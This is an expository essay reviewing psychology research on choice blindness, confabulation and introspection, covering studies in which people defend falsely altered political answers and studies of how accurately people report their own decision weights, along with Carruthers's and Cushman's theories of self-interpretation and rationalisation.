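Changes in political attitudes seem to last longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, ran the same experiment twice, with 140 people and then 232. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 policy statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out each answer and confirmed what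 it meant, while the other half also explained why they held that view. Participants could change any answer they thought was wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

Everyone rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after a week. The table gives the average shift towards the false answer when people had accepted it, with the two experiments combined.

| What people did with the false answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after a week |
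|---|---|---|
| Confirmed it | 20 points | 10 points |
| Confirmed and explained it | 30 points | 20 points |

After a week, 41% to 47% of the ratings that followed an accepted false answer were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original, compared with 12% to 17% for answers the tablet had not altered.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect, because participants decided for themselves which false answers to accept. They tended to accept them when their original view was mild, and a mild view can cross the middle of the scale more easily. Comparing all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones is safer, because the tablet selected at random which answers to alter. In that comparison, false answers shifted attitudes by 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and by 5 to 7 points after a week. This effect is smaller but still remarkable, given that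 people saw each false answer once.

The same problem affects the conclusion that giving reasons strengthens the shift. Strandberg and colleagues randomly assigned people to explain their answers or not, but those who had to explain corrected more of the false ones, about 55% compared with 45%. Some of them may have noticed the mistake while trying to argue for it, so the false answers they still accepted may have concerned questions on which they had weak views. Across all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, explaining added only about three points to the shift, which could be due to chance. People who talked for longer about a false answer they had accepted also did not shift further. There is therefore good evidence that false answers change attitudes, but only suggestive evidence that inventing reasons increases the change.

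In three studies reported in *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) reversed people's answers to religious questions, such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. A substantial share of participants endorsed and justified the reversed answers. Their later attitudes shifted toward the reversed answers by more than one standard deviation, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect the changes.

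### Inferred attitudes or loosely held ones

One explanation of these shifts, which psychologists call self-perception, is that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they seem to have said, much as they would infer someone else's. A woman who drives across town for Thai food learns something about her tastes from doing so, and people could learn about their politics from a survey form in the same way. *Depolarizing American voters* offers this explanation for a related result, in which altered answers made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least temporarily.

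The best evidence for self-perception is that people shifted after confirming a false answer without arguing for it. Their new ratings also fell roughly halfway between their original rating and the false one, as one would expect if they gave both about equal weight. Among those who gave reasons, their own arguments may also have contributed. Strandberg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people knowingly argued for a view that was not their own and moved towards it anyway. Those people had no false belief about their past answers, so their arguments must have swayed them.

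A less dramatic explanation is that people hold their survey answers loosely. Most people have no settled view on how the state should fund its schools, and they revise their answer when prompted, but they would resist revising a firm commitment. If this is right, people should notice changes to the answers they hold most strongly, and they might notice large changes more often than small ones.

In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) investigated what makes people correct a false answer. They altered three political answers for each of 118 people, who corrected 58% of the altered answers. The table compares their results with those of the earlier surveys.

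| What might predict a correction | Hall and colleagues, moral survey | Hall and colleagues, election survey | Strandberg and colleagues, 2018 | Strandberg and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How extreme the original answer was | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence in that particular answer | Not measured | Not measured | Yes | Unclear |
| Firm convictions or political engagement in general | Convictions no; political activity only for current issues | No | No | No |
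| How far the answer moved | Cannot be separated from extremity | No | Not reported | Unclear |

The results in the first two rows support the idea that people revise weak attitudes and defend strong ones. In the larger of the 2018 experiments, participants' confidence averaged 77 out of 100 for the answers they corrected and 58 for those they left uncorrected. In the Argentine experiment, confidence and strength of agreement also distinguished the answers that were easy to manipulate from those that were hard.

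Although people caught more reversals of extreme answers, in the moral survey they still missed 31% of those at the very ends of the scale, where complete agreement had become complete disagreement. People who described their convictions as strong caught no more reversals than anyone else. They may be poor judges of how firm their own views are, or a general question about conviction may be too vague to predict whether someone will notice that a particular answer has been reversed. Being politically active may have helped with current issues, since politically active people asked about these caught more reversals straight away than politically active people asked about general principles.

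The size of the change is weaker evidence. If people compared the form with a clear memory of their view, they should have caught large changes more easily. In the election survey they did not, but the experimenter had chosen changes that would look believable. In the 2019 study, people may have caught larger changes slightly more easily, but the result was uncertain.

Unaltered answers barely changed on average over a week, which shows that attitudes are not simply made up on the spot. Strandberg and colleagues also cite research in which party allegiance remained unchanged for almost four decades. Hall and colleagues object that anyone who dismisses these attitudes as unreal must conclude that half of Sweden has no articulated views on its most prominent moral controversies.

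The two explanations work best together. People have leanings that will usually produce the same answer a week later if nothing interferes. But on many questions the leaning is too weak to outweigh a form that appears to show they answered differently, so they treat the form as evidence about their own attitudes. When the leaning is strong, they are more likely to decide that the form is wrong.

### Opinions about goals and the pursuit of them

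In the studies of goods, people could be wrong about which option they had picked, but what they wanted from it often stayed the same. The pension saver who defended a biotechnology fund, for example, still wanted European government bonds. In the attitude studies, people could endorse one view of what ought to happen, defend the opposite view minutes later, and still lean towards the opposite view after a week. What someone sincerely says she wants for her country can therefore depend partly on a false belief about what she said before.

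None of these studies followed people to see whether they acted differently. The election researchers measured voting intentions and then explained the trick, so they could not learn whether anyone would have voted differently. Strandberg and colleagues include deeper values, and the behaviour that follows from them, in what remains to be tested. Most of their participants were young people at a Swedish university, who lost nothing by accepting a false answer about schools or the environment.

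People have much more evidence of their commitment to a long-term project than of a rating they marked on a scale. If a medical student saw a form on which she had apparently said that she would rather be a lawyer, she would probably conclude that the form was wrong, because she could weigh it against her years of study, her debts, and everyone who knows her as a future doctor. The election survey hints at this, because about half of the people whose voting intention did not change cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before. Their explanation could be as mistaken as any other, but past votes are at least evidence about oneself that a doctored form cannot erase.

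## When people report their own choices accurately

People are often right about why they chose something, and Nisbett and Wilson noted some of the evidence themselves. Several researchers had asked stockbrokers to assess a series of stocks and then say how heavily they had relied on each indicator, such as growth potential. Others had asked clinical psychologists similar questions about their diagnoses. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed these studies in 1971 and stressed the serious gaps between the weights people stated and the weights their judgements implied. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that the two sets of weights agreed at least partly in almost all the studies.

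Nisbett and Wilson did not take this as evidence of introspection. Stockbrokers learn in training how much each indicator ought to count, so a broker could have stated roughly the right weights from memory before he saw any stocks. They therefore wanted an observer comparison, in which a person counts as aware of an influence only if her report is more accurate than the guesses of outsiders who have a general description of the situation. They suggested asking each broker for his weights before he saw the stocks, or asking him what weights a colleague would use. They suspected that his later report would add little or nothing to these answers.

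People may be introspecting even when they explain their choices no more accurately than observers do. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that similar answers from participants and observers are poor evidence that the participants lack access to their own cognitive processes. If people are clearly more accurate than observers, they have more to go on than the theories everyone shares, but that could be other knowledge about themselves rather than introspection.

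### The job applicant's file

Nisbett and Bellows published the best-known observer comparison in 1977. Female participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Nisbett and Bellows varied five facts: whether the file mentioned that the applicant was very attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her later.

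The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. They then said how each fact had influenced each rating. Nisbett and Bellows calculated the real effect of each fact by comparing the average rating from readers who were told it with the average from readers who were not. Observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

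The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched the observers' guesses and the real effects. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
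| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where the observers did just as well, with a correlation of .98. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted this, since everyone knows that a superb academic record suggests intelligence, but few people would guess that they rate a stranger more favourably because they expect to meet her. The readers' reports and the observers' guesses were so similar that Nisbett and Wilson thought both groups had arrived at them in the same way.

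The correlations are much less reliable than they look, because each compares only five pairs of averages. A correlation of .11 from five pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.86 to .90. A single fact can also account for nearly all of a high correlation. If the academic record raised the intelligence ratings a lot and the other four facts had almost no effect, anyone who knew that good grades suggest intelligence would get a correlation close to 1, even if she knew nothing about the effects of the other facts.

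A group's average can also look more accurate than its members are, because their errors tend to cancel out, as Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) point out in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*. As with the stockings, nobody knows how any one fact affected any one person's judgement.

In 1978, Smith and Miller argued that Nisbett and his colleagues had used the wrong statistical tests in several studies. They reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, which made the claim impossible to refute. They thought researchers should ask when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do.

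Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, found that students reported the influences on their judgments more accurately when they had tried to memorise the facts than when they had formed an impression. They gave 96 business students a similar file in which they varied the academic record, the coffee and the accident. Half the students were told to form an overall impression of the applicant, and the other half to remember as many details as they could. Everyone then rated her on four qualities and reported how the facts had affected the ratings, which gave 12 effects to compare. The reported and real effects correlated at only .25 in the impression group, but at .97 in the memory group.

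The memorisers had probably not observed themselves any better. Both groups reported similar effects (a correlation of .85), but the real effects in one group were unrelated to those in the other. The students who had formed an impression described the memorisers' judgements (.85) far better than their own. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that people who form an impression draw small conclusions as they read and lose track of what led to them. Memorisers make no judgement until someone asks for one, and then they base it on the same causal theories they use to explain it.

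These are also group averages, and some of the differences behind them were small. Still, they illustrate well why accuracy alone does not prove introspection, since the two groups gave nearly the same reports but only one group's were accurate.

### A hundred choices from each person

To find out whether a particular person is right about how she chooses, researchers need to see her choose many times. Morris and colleagues did this in five studies with 1,144 Americans, of whom 723 made choices and 421 were observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, with a table listing nine attributes of each option. In two studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they were real films, and people later had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

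People were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. After the last choice, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute and gave the direction of their preference. They also rated how well descriptions of three common shortcuts fitted what they had done.

Someone using the first shortcut considers only one attribute. With the second, she considers several attributes but gives them equal weight. With the third, she considers which option is better on an attribute, such as which home is larger, but not by how much. The first two cannot be combined with each other, so there are six possible methods, including using no shortcuts.

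Morris and colleagues fitted all six methods to each person's choices to see which explained them best. Only about 40% of people had used no shortcuts, although earlier researchers had assumed that everyone avoided them. To check the procedure, Morris and colleagues ran it on simulated choosers whose methods and weights they knew. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

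### How stated weights are scored

Suppose a woman choosing between two homes cares only about size, kitchen quality and traffic, which she weights at 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4. The traffic weight is negative because she dislikes traffic. On scales from 0 to 1, the first home scores 0.9 for size, 0.2 for its kitchen and 0.5 for traffic, so its value to her is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.58. The second home scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1, so its value is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. She will probably choose the first, though with values this close she might not.

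The researchers don't know her weights, so they look for the ones that best explain her choices. They then compare these fitted weights with the weights she states. An observer who has watched her choose can also guess her weights.

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Her stated weight | Observer's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen quality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Traffic | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

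Calculating the correlation starts with subtracting each column's average from its entries, which gives fitted weights of 0.57, 0.07 and −0.63 and stated weights of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.7. The products of the paired weights add up to 0.69. The squares add up to 0.73 for the fitted weights and 0.74 for her stated weights. Dividing 0.69 by the square root of 0.73 × 0.74 gives a correlation of .94. The observer's guess has a correlation of only .58, because he thought she cared most about the kitchen.

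A correlation ignores how large the weights are overall. If she had stated weights half as large, she would still have scored .94, even though the average gap between her stated and fitted weights would have grown from 0.17 to 0.23. Morris and colleagues therefore measured the gap as well. The correlation also makes it easier for people with simple strategies to score well. A woman who chooses by size alone gets a perfect score by naming that one attribute.

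### How well people knew their own weights

The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was .80 in the first home study, .86 in the second and .57 in the film study. On a scale from −1 to 1, the stated and fitted weights differed by an average of 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21. Morris and colleagues also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of the correlation averaged .44. Only three predicted .80 or higher, and senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging .32.

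About half of the people in the home studies used a single attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. Excluding these people lowers the correlations only to .75, .82 and .52. The others' scores evidently didn't come only from knowing which attributes they had ignored, because the correlations were still .71, .80 and .42 when the researchers looked only at each person's three most heavily weighted attributes. The film result is noticeably weaker on this measure.

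They described their method less accurately. Only 35% and 36% of people in the two home studies, and 47% in the film study, were right about all three shortcuts. Guessing would have produced about 17%. Here the experts' average prediction, 36%, was almost exactly right. So a person may know that size mattered most to her and still be wrong about whether she considered how much larger one home was.

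People's accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested people's attention and reasoning and used questionnaires to ask how well they understood themselves, but none of these measures reliably predicted who would be accurate. People who feel they have unusual insight into their own choices may therefore have no more than anyone else.

### Choosers against observers

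Each observer watched all 100 choices of one person from the first home study or the film study, and had to click the option that person had chosen. The observer then answered the same questions about how that person had decided. Observers, unlike choosers, earned a bonus for accuracy.

The choosers still did better. For homes, their stated weights had an average correlation of .80 with the fitted weights, compared with about .63 for the observers. For films, the averages were .57 and about .32. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to identify the whole method correctly. This was a harder test for the choosers than Nisbett and Bellows's, because these observers had seen the choices and could draw conclusions from them. Neither shared causal theories nor the opportunity to learn from the choices can explain the choosers' advantage.

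Choosers' knowledge of themselves may explain the difference. A woman may know from experience that she would hate living in a small home, and conclude that size must have counted heavily in her choice. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference. Observers similar to the chooser in age, race and gender did no better than other observers, and people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about how they had chosen.

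Neither result is conclusive. Two people of the same age, race and gender can disagree about kitchens, and a person can know that she dislikes traffic without ever having rented. Morris and colleagues asked people how much weight they gave each factor only after they had made their choices. A better check, which Nisbett and Wilson suggested for stockbrokers, would be to ask beforehand too. If those earlier answers were just as accurate, people might only be reporting what they like.

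Memory may also have helped the choosers. People probably remember a decision they made themselves better than one they watched somebody else make, even if they clicked the same button both times. Choosers could then have been drawing conclusions from their behaviour, as observers were, but with better evidence. The bonus gave observers a reason to pay attention, but it could not give them the memory of having made the choices.

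Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that people introspect. They suggest changing how people choose in a way nobody would predict, perhaps with a subtle visual cue, and testing whether people can report the change. If people could, neither general theories nor knowledge of their own tastes would explain their accuracy.

### Influences that were not in the table

The conditions of these studies favoured accurate reports. Participants could see every attribute, and each was a sensible reason to prefer a home or a film. A person choosing a flat in ordinary life has no list of nine attributes to consult, and rain or a friendly agent may sway her.

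Position is a good example because it influenced choices in the stocking study. Morris and colleagues excluded anyone who chose the left or right option more than 80% of the time, and they randomly varied which home appeared on which side. These precautions make sense for measuring how much people value features such as kitchens. But the fitted models had no weight for position, and the researchers didn't ask people whether it had affected them. Someone with a mild preference for the right-hand option could have been unaware of it and still earned an excellent score.

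Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) studied influences of this less obvious kind in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* They tested 11 well-known biases in two studies with 727 people in total. These included anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it, and the halo effect that Nisbett and Wilson had demonstrated with the foreign teacher. After each task, people said whether and how they thought the bias had affected them. Their reports correlated with the actual effects at between .3 and .45, and many people were almost perfectly accurate.

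So people have some awareness of such influences, more than Nisbett and Wilson's experiments might suggest. But correlations of .3 to .45 mean that the reports accounted for only about 9% to 20% of the differences in how strongly the biases affected people. People knew considerably more about the weights they gave to size and traffic. It is also unclear from the correlations whether an outsider who saw the same behaviour could have guessed as well.

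Making 100 choices in a row is also unusual. Cash and Oppenheimer argue that so many choices can tire people and push them towards relying on a single attribute. In their own method, people make only 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes, and then state how much weight they gave each attribute. They found that people who knew their weights better were happier with their choices. This evidence is only suggestive, but the link makes sense, since someone who is wrong about what she wants may tell an estate agent to look for the wrong thing.

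### What Nisbett and Wilson got wrong

For choices between homes and between films, Nisbett and Wilson were wrong to predict that observers would generally do as well as the choosers. They allowed for exceptions, but expected at least those due to a person's unusual reactions to be rare. The choosers' advantage was too large and consistent to treat as an occasional exception.

Their claim about when people go wrong holds up much better. They expected people to report accurately when the real causes are noticeable and plausible, and all nine attributes were both. The home and film studies don't conflict with their evidence that people overlook causes they would never suspect and can credit causes that had no effect.

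It is harder to judge Nisbett and Wilson's central claim, that people have no direct access to the process itself. Suppose a woman decides to choose whichever home has less traffic, and does so a hundred times. She can report the rule because she followed it consciously. Nisbett and Wilson could call the rule an intention, which they always said people know about, and say that the process that carried it out remains hidden. But the rule also accurately describes how she chose, and most people who ask her want that kind of description. If every process that people report correctly is counted as an intention or a passing thought, Smith and Miller were right to complain that nothing could refute the claim.

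People seem to know some parts of how they make a choice but not others. They can often report which features they cared about, and sometimes the rule they followed. Morris and colleagues think people are less likely to be able to report finer details, such as exactly how the mind adds up the evidence for each option until it chooses one.

### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

The timing and wording of a question also affect what people can report. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, distinguished people who say what they are thinking during a task from people who explain afterwards what they did. Someone who thinks aloud only has to say what she is already attending to. If she is attending to a mental image, putting it into words takes a little longer, but she doesn't have to look for anything new.

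When an experimenter asks people for their reasons, the answer may depend on information they never attended to. They can't remember it, so they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained the errors Nisbett and Wilson had found. For example, a shopper who never thought about the position of the stockings could not have remembered it as a cause of her choice.

Ericsson and Simon still did not simply trust what people said. Suppose someone has solved a puzzle and the experimenter asks whether she broke it into smaller steps. A "yes" is weak evidence, because she could easily say it without remembering anything. If she immediately describes a particular step that fits the moves she made, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembers the step. The same standard would improve many studies of the reasons people give for their choices, which accept answers as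 vague as "she has a nice face".

Ericsson and Simon were especially doubtful about general questions at the end of a long series of trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", because by then people have forgotten most individual trials and the steps may have become automatic. Morris and colleagues asked similar questions after 100 choices and still got accurate answers. Ericsson and Simon had allowed that this could happen if a person used the same procedure on every trial and remembered the procedure itself. The people who chose by a single attribute seem the most likely to have done this.

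Later research broadly supports their preference for thinking aloud, with exceptions. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) examined whether talking changes the thinking it is supposed to reveal. It combined 94 comparisons between people who thought aloud and people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants in total. On average, thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, with a correlation of −.03. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the amount of evidence is considerable.

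But an average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students do four kinds of task, either silently or with a spoken report. Thinking aloud lowered their accuracy by 14 percentage points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads, perhaps because talking interfered with remembering the partial sums. It raised their accuracy by 20 points when they worked out which of two gambles had the higher expected payoff. It did not reliably change accuracy on word puzzles or visual pattern puzzles. Ericsson and Simon's theory implied that thinking aloud would not affect accuracy on the gambles but might affect it on the visual puzzles.

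Each student did only one task aloud, so these figures come from six people per task. The experiment is therefore better evidence that thinking aloud can change performance than that it will on any given task. Russo and colleagues still recommend thinking aloud, but advise researchers to include a silent group to check for such changes.

Explanations given afterwards were worse than thinking aloud, even though the students gave them immediately after each problem. When they had only their answer to remind them, they made an average of 4.6 statements about each visual puzzle, compared with 17.7 when they thought aloud. Seeing the problem again helped, and students who looked back at an addition problem even reported more of the early steps (5.2) than those who thought aloud while adding (3.6). Those who thought aloud may have left some steps out, but those who saw the numbers again may also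 have redone the sum and reported that. Russo and colleagues suspect that students often did this.

Guided interviews like Petitmengin's are meant to help people recall a choice without reconstructing it, but even an expert interviewer has to rely on what the person noticed at the time. Thinking aloud has the same limit. A shopper who talked while she compared the stockings might have revealed how she settled a tie. But if something she never noticed had made her favour the last pair, she could not have mentioned it at any stage.

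## What the cases have in common and why people invent reasons

People in these studies were missing different kinds of information. A shopper may never have noticed what swayed her, P.S. could not describe the snow scene that made him choose the shovel, and the man holding the brunette's photograph didn't know that the experimenter had switched the cards. The table compares the main cases, including the choices of homes and films, which people explained fairly accurately.

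| Case | Hidden from the person | What the person still knew | How the error came to light | Strength of the evidence | Could it be a knowing pretence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings | The effect of position, or of the order of looking | Which pair she chose, and how all four looked and felt | Choices favoured the right, but nobody mentioned position | Fair for the group, weak for any one shopper | Yes, if she was hiding that she had no reason |
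| Word pairs | The effect of memorised words on an answer | The words themselves, and the familiar brands | Reports of influence did not match the real effects | Good for the group | Unlikely, as there was nothing to hide |
| Split-brain patients | A picture or command that went only to the right hemisphere | What he had done, and what his left hemisphere saw | The experimenter had supplied the cause | Good for a single act, but from very few patients | Possibly, if he stated a guess as a fact |
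| Faces, jam and pensions | The swap | The option in front of him, and sometimes the original | Some reasons fitted only the rejected option | Good for those reasons, which were a minority in the pension study | Often, at least on a computer |
| Political and moral attitudes | The altered answer or statement | The question, and arguments on both sides | People defended the opposite of what they had marked | Good that they accepted the answer, weaker that their reasons were false | Sometimes, but lasting shifts in attitude count against it |
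| Homes and films | None of the nine attributes | All nine attributes, and their own tastes | Researchers compared stated weights with fitted ones | Good for weights, weaker for the method | No sign of it |

### What the false reasons have in common

Nearly all the false reasons were sensible. They fitted what the person could see at the time, such as a claw, a photograph or a mark on a form. They also drew on ideas that most people around them would accept, such as that people like sheer stockings or that thirsty people get up for a drink. We would expect this if people were using causal theories, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed.

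People also showed little sign that they could tell their false reasons from their true ones. P.S. explained the chicken and the shovel together and in the same tone. But researchers recorded what people said and how sure they sounded, which is only indirect evidence of how giving the reason felt. In Grassi and colleagues' study, some people praised a photograph they knew was the wrong one, and they presumably did feel a difference between doing that and giving a true reason.

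In a commentary on Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the choice-blindness researchers Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall report that some people who accept a swapped option struggle to explain it and sincerely say they have no clue why they chose it. Accounts of this research probably make inventing reasons look more automatic than it is, because fluent answers make better anecdotes.

### Why they are not one phenomenon

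The shopper knew which pair she had chosen. If she was mistaken, it was about what had influenced her choice. A perfect memory would not have corrected the mistake, because she had never noticed the influence.

The man with the brunette's photograph might have known why he picked the blonde when he picked her. His mistake came later and was about which woman he had chosen. His case is therefore poor evidence that people cannot observe themselves choosing, but better evidence that they will explain a choice without first checking whether they remember making it for that reason. If he had clearly remembered being drawn to blonde hair, he would have had grounds to reject the photograph.

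P.S. could not have avoided his error by paying more attention or remembering better, because the part of his brain that answered had not received the picture. If his right hemisphere was a second mind, he was explaining a choice that the other mind had made.

Because of these differences, a method that helps in one case may not help in another. An expert interview helped people notice swapped faces, but there is no reason to think it would reveal an influence the shopper had missed, and P.S. could not have learned about the snow from one.

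The attitude studies differ again, because people who were mistaken about which side they had taken could still give reasons that mattered to them.

The psychologist Tom Stafford doubts that these cases show a general human habit. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford (2020) argues that split-brain patients suggest what people are capable of but cannot show that ordinary people do it often. He also argues that when a psychologist asks which of four identical pairs of stockings is best, the question has no good answer, so it may be reasonable to give a poor one and defend it. This explanation is plausible for the stocking study but less so for the word pairs, because "why did you say Tide?" does have a good answer.

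### Interpreting oneself like someone else

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know their own evaluations and plans well and are ignorant mainly of the processes behind them. The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), arguing that people have no direct access even to their own judgements and decisions, and that they work these out with the same ability they use to understand others. They have more evidence in their own case, because they can observe their inner speech, mental images and bodily reactions as well as their behaviour. But they still have to interpret this evidence, and because the interpretation is quick and unconscious, its result seems to them like direct knowledge.

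Neil Levy, in another commentary on Cushman's article, describes the kind of evidence Carruthers relies on. Experimenters had people write essays arguing against their own views. They paid some of the writers and only asked the others, in a way that was hard to refuse but left them feeling they had agreed freely. Afterwards, the unpaid writers reported beliefs closer to what they had written, while the paid ones did not. Levy says the natural explanation is that people infer their beliefs partly from their behaviour. A paid writer can attribute the essay to the money, while an unpaid one concludes that she must have believed some of it. An onlooker who knew about the money would reason the same way.

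If Carruthers is right, people should misread themselves whenever the evidence is misleading, and make the same mistakes a well-informed onlooker would. The case of P.S. fits this prediction well. An onlooker who knew only about the claw, and saw him point to a chicken and a shovel, might easily have thought of a chicken shed. The altered questionnaires fit too, since people treated a form with their marks on it as evidence of what they thought, much as they would have treated someone else's form.

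The advantage that choosers had over observers in Morris and colleagues' studies is the result that fits worst with the idea that people understand themselves only as they understand others. For homes, the choosers' stated weights explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' guesses did, and for films about five times as much. If the idea were right, a paid observer who had watched all 100 choices should have come closer to the choosers' accuracy.

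Carruthers could reply that the chooser had more to interpret than the observer did. While comparing two homes, she may have said to herself "too much traffic", or pictured a cramped bedroom and felt a slight dismay. The observer saw only her clicks. This is a fair reply, but it makes Carruthers's position less sceptical than it sounds. No observer can hear her inner speech, so interpreting it still counts as introspection, though Carruthers denies that it is direct.

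Morris and colleagues suggest two experiments that could test Carruthers's theory further. The first would guide people to attend inwardly while they choose. They think any improvement in accuracy would be hard to explain by inference, but Carruthers could explain it easily, because someone who attends to her inner speech has more of it to interpret. The second is a better test of his view. It would alter how people choose with a cue whose effect nobody would guess. If people could report the change even when it had left no trace in their words, images, feelings or behaviour, they would have to be learning about it in some more direct way.

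*Telling Just What We Know*, published in December 2025, argues that the stocking study tested people's reasoning about their decisions, not introspection. Carruthers could accept this, but he would deny that the shoppers could have observed the decision itself by introspecting instead.

### Rationalisation as a useful fiction

Carruthers's theory describes how people arrive at explanations of themselves, but not why they would believe false ones and act on them, which looks like a bad habit. The psychologist Fiery Cushman tries to explain what purpose this habit serves.

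Cushman describes rationalisation as rational action in reverse. A rational agent works out what to do from her beliefs and desires. Someone who rationalises acts first, then makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational and adopts them as her own. Confabulation covers only her sincere false account of the act, while rationalisation in Cushman's sense also changes what she believes or wants afterwards.

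Inventing reasons can be useful, Cushman argues, because much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms. These do not work by weighing beliefs and desires, but evolution, experience and culture have shaped them, so the behaviour they produce tends to be sensible. A person who treats such behaviour as if she had reasoned her way to it can learn something new that she can use in later reasoning. In Fiji, for example, a taboo forbids women to eat certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic, though the people who keep the taboo don't know precisely why they should avoid them. A mother who avoids the fish simply because others do might decide that she does so because the fish are dangerous. That was not her reason, but the fish are dangerous, and she can work out from this that she should not feed them to her baby or to someone who is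 ill.

The step from act to belief works like an inference by Bayes' rule. The probability of a belief, given the act, is proportional to how likely the act would be if she held the belief, multiplied by how plausible the belief was beforehand:

P(belief | act) ∝ P(act | belief) × P(belief)

Cushman's example is a woman who knows nothing about snakes and recoils from one by instinct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she initially thinks there is a 20% chance that snakes are dangerous and an 80% chance that they are harmless. She also assumes that people recoil from dangerous animals 90% of the time and from harmless ones 10% of the time. After seeing herself recoil, she should put the chance of danger at (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69%. The idea that snakes shoot crossbows would explain her recoil equally well, but it was so implausible to begin with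 that its probability barely rises.

This explanation of why she recoiled is wrong, since instinct would have made her recoil whatever she believed. But it still helps her learn about snakes, because her ancestors acquired the instinct in a world where many snakes were venomous. Cushman therefore calls rationalisation a useful fiction.

If Cushman's theory is right, invented reasons should change what people later believe and choose, and the choice-blindness studies found such changes. People who missed a swap often chose the formerly rejected face later, and false answers attributed to participants shifted their political attitudes for at least a week. But these cases are also awkward for the theory. A habit formed by long experience may contain useful information, but a swapped photograph reflects only the experimenter's decision to swap it, so anyone who learns from it learns something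 false about themselves.

Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall raise other difficulties in their commentary. Some people accept a swap, argue for the option they had rejected, and then return to their original choice, ignoring their own arguments. These people may be making the best use of the information in their first choice. The commentary also asks whether people who say "I don't know" are irrational if rationalisation is rational. Political and moral opinions are a further problem because people form them partly by explicit reasoning. In studies of these opinions, people seem to be rationalising the output of their own reasoning, but under the theory, reasoning should be learning from something else.

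Cushman replies to his critics that psychologists have looked for rationalisation mainly in cases where it would be a mistake. Experimenters trick people into arbitrary acts because any lesson people draw from such an act must be an error, and is therefore easy to detect. He accepts Stafford's complaint that the effects in these experiments are usually small. In a study by Sharot and colleagues, people picked one of two nonsense words, believing that the words carried hidden information about two holiday destinations. Learning which destination they had "chosen" moved their preference by about 0.06 points on a six-point scale. Cushman thinks a sensible person would learn little from such a choice. Someone in a travel agency who feels drawn to Greece without knowing why has better reason to think she can learn something from the feeling.

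This explains why the shifts after altered political answers were larger. As a proportion of the scale, they were about the same size as the effects in two classic experiments, which Stafford calculates as 11% and 13%. People who saw a false answer thought they had given it deliberately a few minutes earlier, so on Cushman's theory they should have taken it more seriously than a guess between nonsense words, and they did. A simpler theory, that people trust what they think they said, would also explain this.

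Whether rationalisation usually helps people is much less certain. In their commentary, Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle ask for predictions that could fail. If it does help, training people to rationalise should improve their later plans, preventing it should make those plans worse, and people who rationalise more should plan better. They mention cognitive behavioural therapy as possible support, since it gets people to examine why they acted as they did. But they point out that people who constantly go over their past actions tend to be anxious or depressed, and are not especially good planners.

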